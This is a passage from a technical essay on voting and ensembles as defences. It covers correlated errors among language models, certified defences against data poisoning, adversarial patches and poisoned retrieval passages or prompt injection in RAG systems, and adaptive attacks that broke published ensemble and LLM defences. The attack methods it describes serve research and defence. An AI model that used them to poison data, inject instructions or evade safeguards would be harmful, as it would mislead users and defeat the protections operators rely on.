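A NASA-led study, whose team included one of the critics, supported them. It used 20 versions and 921,000 inputs, and it also rejected independence. A single version failed on about 6,000 inputs per million and a system of three on about 200, compared with at most about 110 if the versions had failed independently. That is roughly twice the expected number of failures, whereas the student programs had nearly thirty times the expected number. The overlap evidently varies a lot between sets of programs, so a designer can't rely on a figure from another project.

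Another objection concerned what counts as a failure. If two of three versions produce different wrong outputs, no output has a majority and the system returns nothing. One critic, Mark Joseph, argued that the system produces a wrong result only if the errors match. Knight and Leveson counted both cases as failures, because the purpose of the extra versions is to keep the system working.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that members fail independently at the very high levels of reliability life-critical systems need. Joint failures would have to be so rare that nobody could run enough tests to measure how often they occur.

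### Language models from different companies

N-version programming used to be expensive because each extra version cost about as much as the first. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and people have started experimenting with producing many versions of the same program. Designers also ask several models the same question and take the majority answer, hoping that models from different companies will make different mistakes.

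*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. It used two collections of answers, one from the website HuggingFace, covering 349 models and 12,032 questions, and one from Stanford's Helm project, covering 71 models and 14,042 questions. Two good models will agree on most questions because both are right, so the study looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On Helm, the two gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On HuggingFace, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

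Pairs of models agreed on errors more often if they had the same developer, the same underlying architecture or a similar size. A shared architecture added about 8 percentage points on HuggingFace, and a shared developer added about 7 points there and 2 on Helm. More accurate models also agreed on errors more often, even when their developers and architectures differed. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on errors about 13 points more often than two average models. A group built from the best models available will therefore make fewer errors, but its members are more likely to make the same ones.

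Random guessing is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Part of the agreement above that baseline may therefore come from the questions rather than from anything the models have in common. Whatever the cause, members that choose the same wrong option can outvote the right answer. Shared mistakes also affect systems in which one model checks another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grades were too high for models less accurate than the grader, because wrong answers were marked correct whenever the grader had made the same mistake.

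Shared errors also explain why the vote of fifteen models in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* scored only 84.3%, less than the best single model. The models answered 305 four-option questions, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Fifteen independent models with the same average accuracy, about 75%, would have scored around 98%.

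Some of the hardest questions referred to a document that the models did not have or to a court ruling more recent than their training data. In others the right answer was "both" or "none of the above", and the models tended to prefer a more concrete option. At least one question was faulty. Choosing models from different companies would not remove causes like these. Models of similar ability, rather than models from the same developer, tended to give similar answers. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker Anthropic model.

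Kohli measured the correlation between the errors of nine models from seven developers. The models read pairs of sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each of the 1,000 pairs, and Kohli took their majority view as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8%. Kohli estimated that nine independent models with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%.

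All nine models gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if the models had been independent. Ambiguous pairs, where a "wrong" answer may just be a minority opinion, explain only part of this result. On pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones. Keeping only the best model from each developer lowered the effective number of independent models to 1.9, which fits the finding that accurate models share more errors.

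Adding many more models made no difference. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 models on similar tasks and found between 2.0 and 2.2 effective votes. The same models were worth between 2.3 and 3.8 people when the aim was to reproduce how human opinion divides on each item, rather than to pick the most popular label.

Most of the models in these studies are no longer the strongest available. Newer models may share fewer errors, but the link between accuracy and shared errors gives little reason to expect this.

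### Many answers from one model

A cheaper way to collect votes is to ask one model the same question several times, since its answers vary at random. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, September 2026) measured how much this adds, using 13 openly available models with up to 20 billion parameters and up to thirty answers to each question in mathematics, science and general knowledge. The correlation between answers from the same model ranged from 0.53 to 0.97, with an average of 0.78. The calculation above for fifteen members used a correlation of 0.53, so it matches the most favourable case in the study. At the average correlation, fifteen answers are worth only 1.3 independent ones.

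The answers do not influence one another, but they are correlated because a question that is hard for a model is hard every time it tries. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, asking it more often makes the wrong answer more likely to win the vote. Going from two answers to thirty raised the accuracy of the vote by only 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points, depending on the test. The right answer was often among those given, since the share of questions with at least one correct answer rose by 5 to 20 percentage points as the group grew from one answer to thirty.

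The same limit applies to averages of numbers. A second study, Fortuna and Bertalanič's *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), asked 15 models to estimate quantities that are hard to look up, and collected 2.5 million answers. It split each error into a part common to all of a model's answers to the question and a part that varied between answers. In the median model, the common part made up 91% of the variance. Averaging doesn't remove the common part, which shifts every answer in the same direction, so averaging thirty answers reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. The reduction would have been 74 to 79% without the common part.

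### Where voting and weighting help

A vote usually beats a typical member. In the Colombian study, the vote scored nearly ten points higher than the average model, which is useful to someone who can't find out which model is best. The best group of five different models that Fortuna and Bertalanič assembled scored 83%. Its members averaged 61%, although the strongest scored 87% alone.

Repeated answers from one model are more useful when the model reasons before it answers. Two of the 13 models reasoned first, and their repeated answers were less correlated than the others' (0.66 compared with 0.81). Voting over thirty answers improved their scores by 7.2 and 2.8 points, while the other models gained or lost at most one point. This is probably because separate attempts at reasoning go wrong in different places, while the successful ones all arrive at the same answer. Reasoning does not seem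 to have the same effect across different models. When Kohli asked the nine models to reason step by step, the correlation between them rose from 0.39 to 0.46.

Choosing members whose errors overlap less can also help. Li and colleagues started with groups of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members in each. The models they removed ranked among the six most accurate, and the replacements ranked fifteenth or lower. The vote still became 0.1 to 1.1 points more accurate, because the removed models had mostly duplicated the others' errors. Finding these small gains required questions with known answers.

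Another option is to give members unequal weights. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models to estimate the probability of events that people had bet on in a prediction market. He fitted weights to 160 older questions and tested them on 94 newer ones, whose outcomes none of the models could have seen in training. The weighted forecast had an average squared error of 0.241, compared with 0.313 for a plain average, and it beat every individual model. The largest weights tended to go to models whose errors differed from those of the other models, rather than to the most accurate ones. Nine of the models received negative weights, so the forecast moved away from their predictions.

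This result is less impressive than it looks, because a forecaster who answers 50% to every question would score 0.25. Part of the improvement may come from making overconfident forecasts more cautious. But the weights did extract some information, since the weighted forecast ranked true statements above false ones 63% of the time, compared with 50% for the plain average. Kohli had less success on the sentence-judging task. Weighting the models by accuracy raised the score from 72.0% to 72.2%, and weights based on the correlations between models helped on one set of questions and hurt on another.

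An aggregator can also examine the reasoning behind the answers. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the members' reasoning step by step, found where it diverged, and had another language model decide which branch had better support. With groups of small models, this scored about three points higher than a majority vote. On school mathematics problems where the majority was wrong but a minority was right, it found the right answer 65% of the time, while a majority vote would always fail. The Colombian study concluded that more reliable answers would require better models or better sources rather than consensus, but it tested only a simple vote. However, the auditing method relies on a single model to judge the arguments, so an attacker who can mislead that model does not need to mislead a majority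 of the members.

### Adding an attacker

None of these experiments included an attacker, so they measure how independent the members' errors are before anyone tries to make them fail together. Averages over ordinary questions can hide a few that almost every member gets wrong, and an attacker may need only one. Knight and Leveson chose their inputs at random, but an attacker who could choose the input would look for one of those on which eight versions failed. If the three versions in use were among those eight, all three would fail together. An attacker can also construct an input that causes shared failures, since an adversarial example made for one model often transfers to others.

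An attacker who takes over individual members also benefits from shared errors. Nine models that are equivalent to two independent ones still cast nine votes, and he would normally need to control five of them to decide the result. But if four honest models already agree on the same wrong answer, he needs to control only one more to give that answer a majority.

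## Voting schemes with a proven limit on what one poisoned input can do

A designer can keep one altered input from misleading every member by dividing the material so that each item reaches only a few of them. A poisoned item can then change only a few votes, which won't alter the result if the winner's lead is large enough. This guarantee holds even when members share many of their errors, because the proof depends only on the vote count. However, each member sees less of the material and so makes more mistakes.

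### The margin rule

Suppose fifty models vote on what a picture shows, and "stop sign" beats "speed limit" by 34 votes to 16. Each vote that an attacker switches from "stop sign" to "speed limit" cuts the lead by two. After eight switches, "stop sign" still wins by 26 to 24. After nine, the vote is tied, and the result depends on how the system breaks ties. In general, an attacker who can change k votes cannot overturn a lead of more than 2k. If each poisoned item reaches up to r models, t items can change up to rt votes, so the lead must exceed 2rt to guarantee that the winner stays the same.

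The rule also applies to a count that the attacker may already have altered. If the system counts 34 votes to 16 and the attacker has changed at most eight of them, the same answer would have won without the attack. The number of false votes a result can withstand depends on its margin, so it varies from question to question. It is 19 for a count of 45 to 5 and zero for 26 to 24.

A safe lead shows that the attacker did not pick the winning answer, but that answer may still be wrong. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test cases where the answer is right and no attack within the stated limit can change it.

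### Training data split among many models

In a poisoning attack, someone tampers with the examples a model learns from, for instance by adding mislabelled photographs to a collection that developers gather from the internet. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divided the training examples into separate groups, trained one model on each group and let the models vote.

A fixed formula assigns each example to a group based only on the example itself. For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values and took the remainder after dividing by the number of groups. If the assignment depended on an example's place in the list, inserting one image at the top could move all the others to different groups and change every model. They also fixed the order of the examples and the random numbers used in training, so that an untouched group always produces the same model.

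Adding or removing one example then affects one group and at most one vote. Replacing an example counts as two changes, because the old and new versions may belong to different groups. If the winner has a votes and its closest rival has b, the result withstands (a − b)/2 changes, or (a − b − 1)/2 if the rival would win a tie, both rounded down.

More models make larger leads possible, but they leave each model with fewer examples. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories, the second effect dominated:

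| Models | Examples per model | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes that at least half of the test images withstand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | Fewer than half are right even without an attack |

Handwritten digits are easier to learn from a few examples. With 60,000 digits split among 1,200 models, the vote was 95.9% accurate, and for half of the test images it was proven to withstand 448 changes to the training data. Training the fifty CIFAR-10 models took about 75 minutes on one graphics processor, and the thousand smaller ones took about five hours. Every model also has to run on each new image.

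The defence reduces accuracy much less if the attacker can change only the labels. All the models can then learn what images look like from the whole collection, and only the labels need to be divided among them. With this version, a vote of 1,000 models on CIFAR-10 was 89.0% accurate, and on half of the test images the vote withstood 392 false labels.

Later work has refined the scheme without changing its basic trade-off. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtained stronger guarantees by using each example in several models, in a planned pattern. There may be little room for further improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, both schemes are within a constant factor of the best possible defence when they use the most data-efficient learning method.

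The margin rule pessimistically assumes that a single poisoned example is enough to flip a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) instead calculates how many false labels each model can withstand. For very wide neural networks, this gives much stronger guarantees, and a few robust models can do better than many weak ones.

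A limit of nine changes to 50,000 examples is small. It applies to examples rather than to the people who supply them, so someone whose website contributes a hundred photographs can easily exceed it. Exact copies of a poisoned image all go to the same group and so affect only one model, but an attacker who changes the brightness of one pixel in each copy can spread them over any number of groups.

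The guarantee also covers backdoors, where an attacker uses poisoned examples to make models react to a hidden pattern and later adds the pattern to an input. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this holds only if the pattern does not fool models trained on clean data. An ordinary adversarial example does fool such models, and because all fifty models read the whole image, dividing the training data gives no guarantee against it.

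### Images seen through masks

A designer can protect the image itself by dividing it. An adversarial patch is a small area, such as a sticker on a road sign, where the attacker can put any pattern. Early defences based each vote on a small part of the image, so a patch could affect only the votes based on the parts it touched. But small parts are hard to recognise, so these defences were less accurate. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the best of them identified about 55% of the images, compared with 80 to 90% for undefended models.

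*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) instead hides a small part of the image at a time. The standard version uses 36 square masks, arranged so that any patch up to a chosen size fits completely under at least one. For a patch of 32 × 32 pixels on an image of 224 × 224, about 2% of the area, the masks measure 64 × 64.

A majority vote over the 36 masked images would not be safe. Perhaps only one mask covers the patch, and the attacker may control the answer for the other 35 images. PatchCleanser therefore checks whether the minority is right:

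1. It classifies the image under each mask, and if all the answers agree, it returns that answer.
2. If they disagree, it takes each mask that produced a minority answer, leaves it in place and adds every mask in turn as a second one. If the answer never changes, it returns that answer.
3. If no minority answer passes this check, it returns the majority answer.

The guarantee applies to any image that the model classifies correctly, before an attack, under each mask alone and each pair of masks, 666 combinations in total. When an attacker adds a patch to such an image, the mask that covers it restores the right answer, so the answers in step 1 cannot all be wrong. A wrong minority answer cannot pass step 2, because one of the second masks will cover the patch and restore the right answer. If the majority is wrong, the right answer is in the minority and passes step 2, so PatchCleanser does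 not reach step 3.

In 2021, PatchCleanser correctly classified 83.9% of ImageNet images, compared with 84.8% for the same model without the defence. Its certified accuracy was 62.1% against a patch covering 2% of the image. It took about 0.67 seconds per image. A version with fewer masks took 0.08 seconds, but its certified accuracy fell to 44.3%.

Progress since then has been modest. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 75.5% for a method with a single round of masking, and cites 64.9% as the best earlier result for the same type of model. Its proofs establish that enough masks cover every possible patch, but not that the method then picks the right answer. In the standard version, six masks cover any patch, so the method looks for an answer that appears exactly six times. The proofs don't rule out a patch that makes a wrong answer also appear exactly six times, which would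 leave two candidates. The 75.5% is therefore not a guarantee in the same sense as PatchCleanser's 62.1%.

In a comparison in *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026), PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, reached 81.4% ordinary accuracy and 53.4% certified accuracy against a 32 × 32 pixel patch. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the same idea to images with several labels, and *CertVLA* (2026) extends it to robots that choose their movements from camera images.

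PatchCleanser's certified accuracy is measured on test images known to be clean, so it can't be used to determine whether a particular image, such as a sign ahead of a car, is among the 62%. Zhou and colleagues proved that defences of this type can never certify an image whose patch has already fooled the model, because covering the patch with a mask changes the model's answer, and certification requires the answers to agree. Their own method gets around this by using up to four masks at once. Among images that a 16 × 16 pixel patch had caused the model to misclassify, it identified and certified 35.1%, while PatchCURE certified none. In exchange, certified accuracy on clean images fell from 63.5% to 57.8%. Checking all 50,000 validation images took 34 hours on one graphics processor, or about 2.4 seconds each.

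The guarantee also depends on the attacker using the expected size and number of patches. If a patch is too large to fit under any mask, the proof does not apply. Two patches are harder to defend against than one of the same total area, because the defence must hide both at once and certification must test combinations of four masks. PatchCleanser certified 45.8% of a sample of ImageNet images against two patches of 1% each, compared with 63.2% against one patch of 2%. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, PatchCURE certified no images against two patches of 48 × 48 pixels, which together cover about 9% of the image.

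A mask can also hide the detail a classifier needs. If it covers the digits on a speed-limit sign, 30, 50 and 80 look the same. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied PatchCleanser to German road signs with two ordinary models and certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of the images. Against real patches, the defence lowered the better model's accuracy on attacked signs from 76.6% to 74.6%.

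When Saxena and colleagues trained the models on masked signs, certified accuracy rose to 53.5% for one and 60.0% for the other. With the defence, the better model was right on 93.7% of clean signs and 85.7% of attacked signs. An ordinary model without the defence was right on 99.2% of clean signs. Saxena and colleagues designed the attack patches to fool the undefended model, so an adaptive attack might lower accuracy further, but not below the certified 60.0% on these test images.

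### Documents answered one at a time

Many AI search tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model writes an answer based on web pages the tool has fetched. The model usually receives all the passages together, so one malicious passage can control the whole answer through a false claim or hidden instructions (prompt injection).

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) proposed RobustRAG in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. The model answers the question separately from each retrieved passage, and the system combines the answers. For multiple-choice questions, the system takes a majority vote, and the margin rule applies. A malicious passage can reduce the lead by two votes, because it adds a vote for the attacker's answer and pushes the lowest-ranked honest passage off the list.

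Free-text answers are harder to count because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. If all ten passages produce an answer, it keeps the keywords that appear in at least two answers. The language model then writes the final answer from these keywords, without the passages.

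Suppose one of the ten passages is malicious. Any keyword that appears in two or more honest answers will survive, and one that appears only in the malicious answer, such as "Fuji", will not. The attacker can affect only the keywords that appear in exactly one honest answer, by repeating them in the malicious answer to lift them over the threshold. To certify a question, Xiang and colleagues tried every combination of these keywords and checked that the final answer was always right.

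A second version combines the answers word by word. For each possible next word, it adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to it given each passage. One passage can add at most 1 to a word's total, so if a word leads by more than 1 among the honest passages, one malicious passage cannot displace it.

With ten passages, one of them malicious, the keyword version of RobustRAG certified 38% of the questions in a test about recent news, meaning that its accuracy could not fall below 38% whatever the malicious passage contained. Without an attack, it answered 71% correctly, compared with 69% for the same model without the defence. The attacks that Xiang and colleagues tried did far less damage than the worst case. Under prompt injection, RobustRAG scored 72%, while the undefended system fell to 5%. RobustRAG took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as an ordinary system. The defence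 reduced quality more on biographies, from 78.4 to 64.8 out of 100, because a list of keywords loses much of the detail.

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, avoided much of this loss. Their system also answers from each document separately, but it then uses a second model to check every pair of answers for contradictions. It looks for the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, and prefers higher-ranked documents if there is a tie. The language model then receives the full text of that set. With OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the language model and ten documents, the results were:

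| Defence | News questions, no attack | First-ranked document malicious | Last-ranked document malicious | Biographies, no attack (score out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 49% | 64% | 81.0 |
| RobustRAG (keywords) | 71% | 68% | 70% | 61.2 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% | 80.1 |

Shen and colleagues' system gets better results than RobustRAG but has a weaker guarantee. RobustRAG's certificate holds for a particular question whatever the malicious passage contains. Shen and colleagues proved only that their system is very likely to exclude every malicious document when there are many documents, at most a fifth of them are malicious, and the contradiction checker rarely errs. The checker must be more accurate as the number of documents grows, and with 40 honest documents it can report a false contradiction between two honest answers at most about 1% of the time. The checker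 they used was right about 91% of the time on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one, so it probably does not meet this condition.

*PRA-RAG* (2026) offers another kind of guarantee, a limit on how far poisoned passages can shift the meaning of the combined material. It targets false claims rather than prompt injection.

### Many documents, copied sources and combined answers

Two malicious passages are enough to get "Fuji" past a threshold of two. A higher threshold would stop them, but it would also discard more of the honest keywords. When five of the ten passages were malicious, RobustRAG could not certify any question.

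ReliabilityRAG seems to withstand more malicious documents than RobustRAG, but it relies heavily on the search engine to keep them out of the top places. In a test with fifty documents, it still worked reasonably well when 40% of them were malicious, while RobustRAG's accuracy collapsed at a much lower percentage. But the malicious documents were always the lowest-ranked ones, and for long lists ReliabilityRAG samples the top documents more often. With the study's standard weights, the bottom twenty of fifty documents make up less than 4% of what it samples, while the first document alone makes up 10%. When the researchers attacked only the first document, accuracy on the news questions fell from 72% to 54% with one of the language models.

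All these guarantees are based on counting documents, not independent sources. If one company runs three of the ten websites, or three newspapers repeat the same false press release, a single source has three votes. An attacker can exploit this by publishing one claim under several names, which is a form of Sybil attack. Checking for contradictions does not help, because copies never contradict each other. Six copies of a false report would form a larger consistent set than four independent, accurate reports.

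Answering from each document separately also fails when no single document contains the whole answer. Suppose someone asks which of two bridges is longer, and each length is on a different page. A model that reads one page at a time can only reply that it doesn't know. RobustRAG ignores such replies, and in its tests ReliabilityRAG removed the documents that produced them, so both would discard the pages needed to answer the question.

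Larger groups reduce the number of votes and help only if the right pages end up together. Ten passages in groups of three make four groups, and a vote of three to one is not safe against even one malicious passage. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single passage could answer, and suggested splitting more complex ones into simpler parts. The system could then ask for the length of each bridge separately, but both votes would need a safe lead because one false length can make the comparison wrong.

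## Attack experiments on ensembles whose members read the same input

Most ensembles give every member the whole image or text. This keeps the members accurate, but an attacker who alters the input alters it for all of them and may change every vote at once. Researchers learn how well such ensembles resist altered inputs mainly by attacking them.

### How one input can fool several models

An image classifier gives every possible label a score. Anyone with a copy of the model can calculate how the scores would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker. An attacker changes all the pixels a little to lower the correct label's score, recalculates, and repeats this tens or hundreds of times. Experiments limit the total change, commonly to 8/255, which means that each colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255, may differ from the original by at most 8. People hardly notice a change of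 this size.

An attacker can target an ensemble by adding up its members' losses (a loss measures how wrong a model's answer is) and looking for changes to the input that increase the total. According to *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review of such methods, the first version averaged the models' predicted probabilities, and later ones combined their raw scores or losses.

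An attacker may not need copies of the ensemble's members, because adversarial examples transfer between models. Models trained on similar images tend to rely on similar visual features, so a change that disguises those features from one model often disguises them from others. An attacker can optimise an image against several models he has downloaded and then use it on one he has never seen. Optimising against several models helps because a change that fools all of them is less likely to depend on a quirk of one.

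Even members with unrelated weaknesses offer limited protection. Suppose each member changes its answer once the image has moved a distance d in one particular direction. If all the members share that direction, a move of d fools them all. If three members have directions at right angles to each other, the attacker can fool all three by moving d in each direction, a total distance of √3 × d, or about 1.73d, by Pythagoras' theorem. Fooling a majority means fooling only two, which takes about 1.41d. Fooling all n such members takes √n times the distance needed for one, so fooling a hundred takes only ten times as much. To block the attack completely, the members would need conflicting weaknesses, so that a change that fools one makes another more confident in the right answer.

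### Combined defences in 2017

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether several weak defences add up to a strong one. They chose two whose designers had meant the parts to complement each other, and assembled a third themselves:

- Feature squeezing runs one classifier on the original image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy, and raises an alarm if the outputs differ too much. Its designers had reported 99.74% accuracy in telling normal images from adversarial ones.
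- An ensemble of specialists adds classifiers that each know only some of the labels to a generalist that knows them all. Low agreement among them suggests an attack.
- The third defence combines three detectors from separate research groups and raises an alarm if any one of them does.

The earlier tests of feature squeezing and the specialists had used attacks designed without knowledge of the defence. He et al. instead used attacks designed with full knowledge of the defence and optimised against all its parts together. These attacks succeeded on every image they tried, so they compared how much each image had to be changed, measured as the L2 distance between the original and altered images with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

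| Defence | Images | Distortion with no defence | Distortion for the strongest part alone | Distortion for the combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | Handwritten digits | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Specialists | Handwritten digits | 1.38 | Not reported | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | Not reported | 0.18 |

On the digits, an attacker had to change the image more than three times as much to beat feature squeezing as to beat the undefended classifier. Most of this increase came from reducing the colours, and the combination required only 23% more change than that step alone. On CIFAR-10, the combination appears weaker than colour reduction alone. The attack on colour reduction probably missed smaller changes that would have worked, since an image that passes the combined check will normally also fool the classifier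 after colour reduction. The figures therefore show how much distortion was enough for an attacker, who might manage with less.

The specialists raised the required distortion by 81%. To produce any given wrong digit, the attacker had to fool eleven classifiers (the generalist and ten specialists). If their weaknesses had been unrelated in the sense of the calculation above, the attack would have needed about 3.3 times as much distortion, but it needed only 1.8 times as much. Some of the increase may also have come from the harder task of producing a particular wrong digit.

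The three detectors raised the distortion by 60%, but only to 0.18, which is less than one step out of 255 per colour value when spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image. He and colleagues suspected that images made to evade one detector would also evade the others, so they tested such images on the other two. Between 18% and 96% evaded the second detector, depending on the pair. They concluded that combining weak defences does not make a strong one.

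### Training members to disagree

Designers can try to train members that do not share weaknesses. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes training three networks to agree on the right answer but spread the remaining probability differently over the wrong ones. Given a picture of a dog, all three should rank "dog" first, but one might give the remaining probability to "car", "frog" and "ship", and another to "plane", "truck" and "cat". An attack that pushes the first network towards its second-ranked label should then have less effect on the others.

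To measure this, they took each network's probabilities for the wrong labels, scaled them into a vector of length 1, and made these vectors the columns of a matrix M. The diversity is det(MᵀM), the squared volume that the vectors span. It is 1 if the vectors are all at right angles and 0 if two of them are identical. Training rewarded the logarithm of the diversity, together with a term that keeps some probability on the wrong labels. Without that term, training would push the networks to put all their probability on the right label, leaving no wrong-label probabilities to diversify.

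The ensemble became slightly more accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, although each member became slightly less accurate. Under an attack that could change each colour value by up to 0.01, or about 2.5 on a scale of 0 to 255, the ensemble classified 48.4% of the images correctly, compared with 23.4% for three networks trained in the usual way. But the attack took only ten steps, each a tenth of the permitted change, so later steps could do little to correct earlier ones.

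A year later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked the same trained networks within the same limit. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. With 250 steps it was 10%, and after three attempts per image it was 7%. They then switched to an attack that starts from a heavily altered image the ensemble already misclassifies and moves back towards the original. This brought accuracy to 5%, and a few repetitions brought it to 0%. The diversity training had made adversarial examples harder to find with a short search, but every image still had one.

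Tramèr and colleagues broke two more ensembles in the same study. In one, each member learned a different yes-or-no question about the image, such as whether it belonged to a particular half of the categories, and the pattern of answers identified the category. The redundancy was meant to correct errors, as in codes for noisy telephone lines. Its designers had reported 57% accuracy at a limit of 8/255, which Tramèr and colleagues reduced to less than 5%. They had doubted the original evaluation because the defence still appeared to be right nearly 40% of the time when each pixel could change by half its full range. That is enough to turn any image into a uniform grey square, so a correct test should have left the ensemble guessing. The original attack had failed because of rounding problems in how the ensemble combined its members' outputs.

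The other ensemble took a majority vote of three networks that used different levels of numerical precision. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the average of the three networks' probabilities, although they knew this did not match the voting rule. Accuracy fell to 1.5% at a perturbation limit of 8/255, whereas the designers had reported 13.5% at a limit about three times as large.

*Learning from Peers* (2025) lists five other methods for making ensemble members diverse, some of which train the members to be vulnerable to different pixel changes. Such training can conflict with making each member robust. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) found that limiting how sharply each network reacts to small changes made the networks individually harder to fool but also more alike, so more attacks transferred between them. It proposes a training method that reduces this transfer and reports better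 results against attackers who have no access to the networks. *CEAR* (2026) combines diversity training with certified guarantees.

*AdROD* (2026) generates a group of object detectors for use in cars, each of which applies its own transformation to the camera image before processing it. Compared with detectors that differ only in their internal weights, this lowered the attack success rate by an average of 26.3 percentage points, but it also somewhat reduced accuracy on unaltered images. But *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) also studied an ensemble of transformed images, and found that it lacked the expected robustness once the attacks took the transformations into account.

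### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed an ensemble inside a single network. A network processes an image in a series of layers, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan noticed that when an attack made the final layer classify a dog as a car, the middle layers still mostly represented a dog. They therefore trained a small classifier on each of several layers and combined the results. The network also received four copies of the image at different resolutions, each with random noise, shifts and changes of contrast and colour.

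If the layers' scores were simply averaged, one layer with an extreme score could decide the result. Fort and Lakshminarayanan instead adjusted the scores so that no layer or label could dominate, then took a middle-ranking score for each label (the third-highest, in the code they released). They expected this to make attacks harder, because the layer that supplies this score keeps changing as the image changes. They tested the defence with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong automated attacks, at a limit of 8/255, and reported 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred categories.

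Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with the released code, which gave 62% on CIFAR-10 instead of 72%. (The higher figure came from larger models and longer training, which the designers had not released.) They then strengthened the attack step by step:

| Attack at 8/255 | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
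|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Ordinary gradient attack with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Same attack, optimised against a version that averages the layers | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also averaging over the random noise and shifts | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Also using a different loss and more averaging | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Better of two such attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The changing third-highest score frustrated the attack only by making its calculations misleading, a problem known as gradient masking. Zhang and colleagues attacked a version of the defence that used a plain average instead, for which the calculations work, and found that many of the resulting images also fooled the real defence. This transfer produced the largest single improvement on CIFAR-10.

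They also showed that the original test could have revealed the problem. They altered the classifier so that every test image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack on it. The attack succeeded on only 60% of the images, so its failures against the real defence were weak evidence that the defence was robust.

An earlier version of the evaluation contained a bug that let the attack change images ten times as much as the rules allowed. Fort found the bug, and the figures in the table come from the corrected version. They are based on 100 images and have a margin of error of a few percentage points.

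### What makes a test convincing

A failed attack is the weakest evidence for a defence when the attack was designed for a different target. Adversarial examples made for an ordinary network exploit that network's weaknesses, so almost any change to the network will make some of them fail. Such a test therefore measures how much the new defence differs from the old target, and an attacker who knows about the defence can design new examples against it.

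Researchers have known for years that defences should be tested with adaptive attacks, but these are hard to do well. Nearly all of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had already faced attacks that their designers considered adaptive. Often the designers had reused a method that had beaten an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one.

Defences for language models have repeated the pattern. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve of them, most of which had originally shown attack success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the rate rose above 90% for most. Against two defences that mark or repeat the trusted instructions, it rose from as low as 1% to more than 95%. These results do not show that diversity or voting is useless. Tramèr and colleagues say that some of the techniques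 they broke may still add robustness, but that only a strong adaptive test could establish this.

### One picture and six commercial models

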